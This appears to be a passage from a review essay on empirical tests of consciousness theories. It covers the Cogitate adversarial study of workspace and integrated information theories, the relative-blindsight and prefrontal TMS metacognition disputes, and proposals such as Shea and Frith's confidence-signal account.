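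In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) studied 256 people. They scanned blood flow in the brains of 120, measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Scanning shows fairly precisely where activity occurs but is slow. Magnetic recording is fast but locates activity imprecisely. Electrodes are fast and locate activity precisely, but cover only the parts of the brain that doctors need to examine. For the scans and magnetic recordings, the team used a third of the data to refine its methods and drew its conclusions from the rest.

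People saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each item faced forward, left or right, but its direction never mattered to the task. In each block, people pressed a button if they saw either of two targets. When the targets were a certain face and a certain object, the letters were irrelevant, and in other blocks the faces and objects were irrelevant.

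The team first tested whether a program could tell what people were looking at from activity in different parts of the brain. To make sure the program wasn't relying on the task, they trained it on faces and objects that were irrelevant to the task and tested it on relevant ones, and vice versa.

| What the program had to tell apart | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from objects (guessing gives 50%) | Over 95% (electrodes), about 75% (scans) | About 70% (electrodes), about 60% (scans) |
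| Front, left and right views of a face (guessing gives 33%) | About 95% (electrodes), 75% (magnetic fields), 45% (scans) | No better than guessing (electrodes and scans), 35% (magnetic fields) |

The prefrontal cortex, especially its lower part, therefore carried information about whether people saw a face or an object, even when this didn't matter to them. But it carried little or no information about which way the face was turned. The 35% may come from activity further back, since magnetic recordings can pick up signals from neighbouring areas. The electrodes also found no prefrontal trace of *which* face, object or letter people saw. At the back of the brain, they did pick up which object, letter or made-up letter people saw, but not which face.

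The second question was how the brain maintains an experience over time. Integrated information theorists predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was shown. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared and another after it disappeared, with the information stored without sustained activity in between.

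At the back of the brain, only 25 of 657 electrodes responded for as long as the picture lasted. In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A more exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with a pair of bursts, but they came earlier than predicted. The method could detect such a pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas.

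The third question was which areas work together. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised throughout an experience, but they did not. Workspace theorists expected a brief connection between the visual areas that respond to faces or objects and the prefrontal cortex. The measure the team had chosen in advance did not show this connection either. A different measure, added later, did show a brief connection with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time.

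### What the results mean for workspace theory

The results support the idea that seeing a picture produces a brief burst of prefrontal activity, whether or not people have to do anything about it. They count against two other parts of workspace theory. There should have been a second burst when the picture vanished, because people then saw a blank screen, which should have entered the workspace as a new content. If an experience consists in what the workspace broadcasts, the broadcast should also include which way a face is turned, since people can presumably see that.

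Dehaene replies in the supplement to *Adversarial testing* (2025) that people may have been aware of each picture only briefly, before their minds turned to something else. They had seen hundreds of pictures, and their task did not require them to notice when one disappeared or which way it faced. So perhaps nobody consciously noticed the disappearance, and some people may never have been aware of the direction. He also argues that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are so mixed together that electrodes and scanners, which pool the activity of many neurons, cannot distinguish them.

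The last point is plausible, given what Kapoor found in individual neurons. The suggestion about direction is harder to believe. People had to recognise a particular face from any angle, and someone who looks at a large, clear face for a second and a half surely sees whether it is a profile or a front view. But the suggestion could be right about the later part of each trial. Block would say that people kept experiencing the face while their thoughts moved elsewhere, and Dehaene would say that the experience ended when their attention did. The study can't settle this, since it did not measure how long people experienced each picture.

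Dehaene also objects that every picture was clearly visible, so nobody could compare conscious with unconscious processing. He points out that visual neurons respond selectively even under anaesthesia, so the lasting activity at the back of the brain need not be conscious. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a separate defence of the theory, also objects to the missing comparison. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the prefrontal burst, which might be unconscious processing too, or an idle thought that the picture is a face.

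Some of the defence also depends on changing the predictions. The separate reply counts the prefrontal burst as a success because it fell in the "predicted" window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, but the planned window was 300 to 500. In Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, whose co-authors include the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, a second burst is no longer a direct prediction, because it should occur only if someone is aware that the stimulus has ended. They also say that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the person is conscious of it, whereas in the Cogitate plan it was stored silently.

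The new version fits the rest of the theory better, since silently stored information is outside the workspace and so not conscious. But because the theory was changed after a failed test, the change can't count in its favour until the new version passes another test. Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, still presents ignition, the theory's central idea, as a key prediction.

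The results also count against versions of higher-order theory in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the detail of what people see, but much less against versions in which it only marks a visual signal as real. Lamme's theory also predicts that the back of the brain carries the content of experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that such a test counts against a kind of prediction rather than a single theory, so that theories making the same prediction succeed or fail together.

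Mudrik and colleagues think the evidence as a whole shows that both sides are partly right. Removing the need to report greatly reduces frontal activity, so they think workspace theorists should stop describing broadcast as activity across the whole brain. But most studies still link some part of the prefrontal cortex, often the lower part, with conscious seeing. They think this challenges the claim that activity in sensory areas is enough for experience.

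They are right about the first point. The second depends on the assumption that the remaining frontal activity is part of the experience, or at least necessary for it. Block would say that this activity comes from thoughts people have *because* of their experience, and the experiments used to support the second point do not rule this out.

### Is experience continuous?

Both sides of the Cogitate study assumed that people experienced a picture for as long as it was on the screen. Two members of the consortium, the philosopher Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, now question this sort of assumption. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they suggest that waking experience may be less like a continuous stream, as is commonly believed, and more like ragtime, with uneven rhythms and offbeat notes. They also suggest that the idea of a stream has helped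 to bring the science of consciousness to a standstill.

If they are right, how long a picture stays on the screen is a poor guide to how long someone experiences it. Brief prefrontal bursts would then be less surprising, and lasting activity at the back of the brain would no longer clearly support integrated information theory, because that activity could be keeping information ready for occasional experiences.

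The suggestion is hard to test because the refrigerator light problem arises again. Asking someone whether she is still experiencing a picture may bring the experience back, so she would not notice any gap. Dehaene wants a new experiment in which people estimate how long they were aware of each picture, but their estimates would depend on memory and on their beliefs about what experience is like.

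### Changing prefrontal activity

All these experiments record brain activity that accompanies experience. Another approach is to interfere with the prefrontal cortex and see what changes. Gibbons and colleagues plan to do this in animals that see or hear clear stimuli, some of which require no response. They will stimulate the prefrontal cortex electrically in monkeys and switch off parts of it with light in mice, while recording from individual neurons. They will test whether a program can still identify the stimulus from activity further back in the brain. Workspace theorists predict that the interference will affect the program's accuracy, while integrated information theorists predict that the program will still be able to identify the stimulus.

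This would show whether sensory and parietal areas need the prefrontal cortex to represent a stimulus, but not whether the mouse still experienced the stimulus. If the information survived, a workspace theorist could say that it had become unconscious, as Dehaene says of visual responses under anaesthesia. If it deteriorated, Block could repeat that frontal areas are only a cause of experience. Since a mouse cannot say what it saw, the experimenters would need some other sign of its experience that both sides accept.

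## Tests that separate global workspace from higher-order theories

Global workspace theory holds that a content is conscious because many brain systems can use it, while higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious because the person represents herself as being in it. Supporters of both views often look for the crucial process in the prefrontal cortex, so evidence that experience depends on this area would not show which view is right. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that an experiment can decide between theories only if the theories make opposed predictions about what it measures.

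Opposed predictions are hard to find because the conditions the two theories set for consciousness usually occur together. If you see a cup, you can pick it up, remember it and talk about it, and you can also think that you are seeing it. Workspace theorists would expect this, since broadcast content also reaches the systems that form thoughts about one's own mind. But there are at least four cases in which the theories could make different predictions.

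| Case | Global workspace theory | Higher-order theories |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies two displays equally well but sees one more clearly | The clearer display gets into the workspace more often or more strongly | The visual system can represent both equally well, as long as the higher-order states differ |
| Many systems use a content, but the person does not represent herself as being in a state with that content | Conscious | Not conscious |
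| Peripheral vision is vague but seems rich | The experience is only as detailed as what the workspace broadcasts, and the person may believe it is richer | Rosenthal and Brown: the experience is rich. Lau: it is more vivid than the signal warrants |
| A person represents herself as seeing green, but nothing in her visual system represents green | She may consciously think that she sees green, but she has no visual experience of it | Rosenthal and Brown: she experiences green. Gennaro: she doesn't |

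The theories disagree most sharply about cases where many systems use a content but the person doesn't represent herself as having it. Suppose someone's workspace broadcasts every detail of a face, so that she can describe it and decide to avoid its owner, but she has no representation, even an unconscious one, of herself as seeing it. Nobody has found a clear example, and it isn't obvious how anyone could recognise one. If she said "I see a face", a higher-order theorist would take this as a sign that she represented herself as seeing it. If she said she saw nothing, a workspace theorist could reply that the content hadn't reached the systems she used to answer. Most experiments have therefore used displays that people identify equally well, although the theories disagree less about these.

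### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

People usually identify things better when they see them clearly. If a brain area is more active when people see a shape than when they miss it, the extra activity may only show that they processed the shape better. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Lau and Passingham tried to avoid this problem by finding two displays that people identified equally well, though they reported seeing one more often than the other.

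In one experiment, researchers flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask whose inner edges touched the outline of the shape without covering it. People said which shape it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed. Masks like this reduce accuracy most at intermediate delays, so a short delay and a long one can give the same accuracy. People were about equally accurate when the mask started 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but they said "seen" less often at the shorter delay. Brain scans showed more activity at the longer delay in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper sides of the frontal lobes.

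This is to be expected if higher-order states can vary while first-order states stay equally good. But workspace theorists can explain it too. Choosing between a square and a diamond is a simple task that people have prepared for, so unconscious processing could often give the right answer. The shape might then have reached the workspace less often at the shorter delay without making people less accurate, and the extra prefrontal activity would be ignition.

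Equal accuracy on one simple task doesn't mean the content was equally available to every system. A better test would compare performance on the two displays across a range of tasks, including some people couldn't prepare for, such as being asked without warning to name something of the same shape. If workspace theory is right, people should do worse on these tasks with the display they report seeing less often. If people did equally well on every task and still reported seeing one display less often, workspace theorists would have trouble explaining why.

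It's also unclear whether the two displays were matched. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, got the same result with 30 students, but think people were judging different things at the two delays. When the mask follows very quickly, the visual system fuses it with the shape into one image, with four small black triangles visible between them. People can work out from the triangles whether the shape was a square or a diamond, whereas at the longer delay they see the shape itself. So people may have said "guessed" more often at the shorter delay because they had inferred the shape from less noticeable clues.

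To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo showed people a target made of two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and asked which column had the gap. The mask was more columns of dots on either side, so fusing it with the target gave no extra clue. People were about equally accurate at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at 56 and 112. Within each pair of delays, they said "seen" about equally often.

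In a further experiment, they changed the instruction for when to say "seen" from "if you actually saw the target" to "if you think that you saw the target". People said "seen" much more often, but were no more accurate. Reports of awareness can therefore change a lot with the wording of the instruction, even when people process the display equally well.

Two people can also get the same percentage of answers right but differ in sensitivity. Someone with a d′ of about 1.05 and no preference for either answer gets 70% right, and so does someone with a d′ of about 1.4 who strongly prefers to answer "square" (c = 0.8 or −0.8, depending on which answer counts as a "yes"). Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* and found that the difference in awareness disappeared when they measured performance with a forced-choice task that such preferences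 do not affect.

Jannati and Di Lollo think their results fit workspace theory, because awareness and accuracy rose and fell together. They accept that this doesn't count against higher-order theories, which are neutral about whether awareness improves performance. So the criticisms remove some evidence for higher-order theories but add little for workspace theory.

The blindsight patient G.Y. reported awareness more often in his sighted field than in his blind field, even when he performed equally well in both. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues, in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, conclude that the prefrontal and parietal activity that accompanies awareness reflects more than better performance. But this result doesn't favour higher-order theories over global workspace theory, because both theories predict more activity in these areas when G.Y.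 is aware.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Interfering with a brain area can show whether it plays a causal role, which scans cannot show. If stimulation disrupted people's awareness of their own perceptions but left those perceptions widely available across the brain, the result would come close to the case on which the theories disagree most.

In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and their colleagues applied rapid magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 20 people, for 20 seconds on each side. Experimenters think this stimulation reduces activity there for up to 20 minutes. People saw a square and a diamond side by side, said which was on the left, and rated their view as clear or unclear compared with other trials. The program adjusted the shapes' contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. After the stimulation, people rated the shapes as less visible when they answered correctly,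 and their metacognitive sensitivity fell. Sham stimulation did not have this effect.

The size of the effect is easiest to see in meta-d′ − d′, which compares how well people's ratings track their accuracy with how well they do the task. It is zero if the ratings use all the information that the answers do. One of the original team later helped to build a simulation of the result, in which d′ was about 1.70 before stimulation and 1.71 after, while meta-d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.17. So

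before: 1.56 − 1.70 = −0.14

after: 1.17 − 1.71 = −0.54

The change is −0.40, a large drop in metacognition with no drop in performance.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, did not find the effect in two experiments. In the first, they stimulated 90 people, each at one of several sites. The main comparison was between 12 people stimulated on both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 12 stimulated at the top of the head. The two groups' changes in metacognition differed by 0.06, a small difference in the opposite direction to the effect.

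The second experiment used results from 17 people. After prefrontal stimulation, the measure fell by at least 0.4 in three people and rose by at least that much in four. Six of these seven also showed a clear change when the experimenters stimulated the top of the head, so the measure seems to vary a lot within individuals for reasons unrelated to the prefrontal cortex.

Bor and colleagues had excluded people whose hit or false alarm rates were below 5% or above 95%, because the function z, which converts these rates into distances, changes very quickly near 0% and 100%. Raising a hit rate from 50% to 54% increases z by 0.10, but raising it from 95% to 99% increases z by 0.68. At such extreme rates, a few unusual answers can greatly change meta-d′. The rule excluded 27 of the 90 people in the first experiment and would have excluded 13 of the 20 in the original study.

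When Bor and colleagues put these people back into the analysis, the two groups did differ significantly (p = 0.037, one-sided test). But this was more because the group stimulated at the top of the head improved (0.45) than because the prefrontal group declined (−0.29). They concluded that the original result might be an artefact of unstable data.

### The dispute over the replication

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) drew the opposite conclusion in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Maniscalco had worked on the original experiment. The three simulated 1,000 experiments in which stimulation impaired metacognition and 1,000 in which it had no effect. The false positive rate was about 5% whether or not they excluded people with extreme rates.

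They then counted how often they got the pattern that Bor and colleagues reported, with a significant effect that disappeared after the exclusions. This happened in 8.9% of the experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If one starts by thinking that the effect is as likely to be real as not, the probability that it is real is then

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 75%

In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) answered that they had excluded people because meta-d′ no longer measured their metacognition, regardless of how this affected the false positive rate. They also objected that the simulations used settings from the original study, and that two other ways of calculating the measure showed no effect even with everyone included.

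Bor and colleagues seem right that the 75% figure is too high. It is based only on a result being significant before the exclusions and not after, and leaves out the second experiment and the size and direction of the changes. A starting probability of 50% is also less clearly justified, because prefrontal stimulation might improve metacognition, as Rahnev and colleagues had found in 2016.

But Ruby and colleagues' simulations also show that the failure to replicate is weak evidence against the effect. With the exclusions, an experiment like Bor's first one would detect a real effect only 41% of the time, so it would fail 59% of the time if the effect were real and about 95% of the time if it weren't. A failure is only about 1.6 times as likely without an effect as with one, so someone who was undecided should still be fairly undecided.

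Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, tried again, testing the same people in every condition and stimulating a sensory area as a control. Prefrontal stimulation had no effect on visibility ratings or metacognition in the original task. It did make metacognition worse in a second task, which used shapes that people see only because the visual system fills in missing edges. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex supplies expectations, which matter more when the shape is not really there. This may be right, but they analysed only 21 people and found the effect in one of two tasks, so the result needs to be replicated.

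Researchers have also reported effects on metacognition from stimulating other frontal areas. Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, found that stimulating an area above the eyes made people more confident but made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Parts of the prefrontal cortex plausibly affect how people judge their own perceptions, but there is only poor evidence that disabling the dorsolateral part makes these judgements worse.

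### Would a reliable effect favour higher-order theories?

If the 2010 result is correct, higher-order theorists can say that the stimulation damaged people's representations of their own seeing, so the shapes looked less clear. Workspace theorists can say that the workspace kept broadcasting the shapes, which is why people still identified them, but that the stimulation disrupted a system that receives the broadcast and evaluates how good a perception is. On that account, people's experience stayed the same, but they judged it less well. Jannati and Di Lollo suggest that the stimulation may instead have interfered with making perceptual decisions, a known function of the area.

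The experiment would be stronger evidence for higher-order theories if people saw the shapes less clearly, rather than just rating them differently, so the choice of rating matters. Rounis and colleagues asked people how clear the shapes were, while Bor and colleagues asked whether they had any confidence in their answers, a question the team thought was easier to understand.

Confidence in an answer differs from the visibility of a stimulus, as Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) found in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*. They asked 20 people to judge the tilt of faint stripes and to rate both their confidence and how visible the stripes were. At the highest contrast, confidence averaged 92% of the scale and visibility 73%. Confidence better predicted whether an answer was right, but when people answered wrongly, only the visibility ratings rose with contrast. So someone can be confident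 about a stimulus she hardly saw, or see a stimulus fairly well and still get it wrong.

People can have good metacognition even when they deny seeing anything. Rausch and Zehetleitner describe experiments in which people noticed their mistakes about a masked digit on trials where they said it wasn't visible. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* uses two metacognition studies to argue that people can be aware of a mental state that isn't conscious, which would refute the claim that such awareness is enough to make a state conscious.

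Higher-order theorists can reply that these people aren't aware of their perceptions in the right way. Someone might notice that she answered hesitantly and infer that she was probably wrong, without representing herself as seeing a digit. This reply is reasonable, but if people can judge their answers well without the kind of awareness the theory requires, then good metacognition is not good evidence of that awareness, and a drop in metacognition after stimulation is not good evidence of its loss.

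### ETHOS and its sister project

Structured collaborations, in which rival theorists agree on tests in advance, might do better. The ETHOS project, launched in 2024, compares higher-order theories with one another. Besides the hypnosis experiment, it plans an experiment on whether higher-order states are detailed or sparse, and a brain-imaging study of how people distinguish perceiving something from imagining it. Its directors, Stephen Fleming and Axel Cleeremans, have contributed theories but are not running the experiments, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds the project. The project is due to end in September 2028, according to the foundation's grant record, *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*. No main results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

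Even a clear result might not count against workspace theory. Suppose a hypnotised person says that a red apple looks green while her visual areas still represent red, the result that would favour Rosenthal and Brown. Because she can say this, the content "green" is available to speech and reasoning. Workspace theorists could say that hypnosis produced a green image, which the workspace then broadcast. To rule this out, the experimenters would need to show that nothing in her brain represented the apple as green except a representation of her own seeing.

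The sister project tests two higher-order theories, Brown's and Lau's, against Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes two experiments. The first concerns colour at the edge of vision, where people may experience more than their visual areas represent, an effect called inflation. Ned Block, a project leader, says the team has found inflation in behaviour. Biyu Jade He, the project's director, says the early results weakly support higher-order theories but are not conclusive.

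In the second experiment, people look at pictures that change gradually, and often miss the changes. The researchers want to know whether prefrontal activity tracks what people experience when the analysis accounts for what they do with the experience afterwards. So far, they have reported that people store several versions of a picture, but the longer-lasting versions have too little detail to reveal the change and the more detailed ones fade too quickly. This helps explain why people miss the change, but doesn't show what they experienced. The team expected the brain scans to provide the strongest evidence and hoped to finish both experiments in 2025, but the main results don't seem to have appeared by December 2026 either.

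This project doesn't test workspace theory, although it too is a first-order theory. If people experience more colour than their visual areas represent, that is a problem for Lamme's theory, which holds that activity in those areas is enough to make the experience what it is. It is less of a problem for workspace theorists, who can say that memory and expectation supply the missing colour and that the workspace broadcasts the result. Similarly, if prefrontal activity follows experience, both higher-order and workspace theorists can cite the finding as support.

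### Shea and Frith's combined view

The theories may be hard to separate because each describes part of the same process. In 2019, the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the psychologist Chris Frith argued that the workspace can function only if the contents it broadcasts come with signals about how reliable they are.

Suppose a phone rings in a dim room. You see something that looks like a phone 10 degrees to your right, and the ringing seems to come from 20 degrees to your right. If your visual estimate typically errs by about 2 degrees and your hearing by about 4, the best way to combine them is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. Vision then gets four times the weight of hearing, and the best estimate is

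(4 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 5 = 12 degrees

Without information about reliability, you might take the average, 15 degrees, or rely on the less reliable sense. A specialised system that always combines the same two signals can have the right weights built in. But the workspace brings together contents that may never have been combined before, such as a glimpse, a memory and something a friend said. Shea and Frith therefore think each content needs a confidence signal that the receiving systems can compare across contents.

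If metacognition is part of how the workspace functions, we wouldn't expect to find a healthy workspace without any metacognition. Evidence that prefrontal areas contribute to confidence would then support both global workspace and higher-order theories.

This brings workspace theory close to Lau's theory, in which a mechanism classifies sensory signals as reliable perceptions or noise. The theories still differ on content that the workspace broadcasts with a very low confidence signal, or with none. A workspace theorist can say that the person experiences this content but uses it badly, while Lau would say that she doesn't experience it if the mechanism classifies it as noise.

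The combined view does less to reconcile the workspace with Rosenthal's and Brown's theories, which require that the person be represented as seeing the phone. A confidence signal might represent only something about the phone, such as that it is probably on the right. Someone could therefore accept everything Shea and Frith say about confidence and still deny that experience involves awareness of one's own states.

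Their claim about the workspace could be tested with prefrontal stimulation, if researchers can find a kind that reliably makes metacognition worse. If the claim is right, people should become worse at combining sight and hearing in unfamiliar tasks, where they have to judge how much to trust each sense, but no worse when they rely on one sense. This would show that the workspace needs confidence signals. To test whether experience needs them too, researchers would have to ask people how clearly they saw things, but a drop in these ratings could again mean either that people saw less clearly or that they had become worse at judging what they saw.
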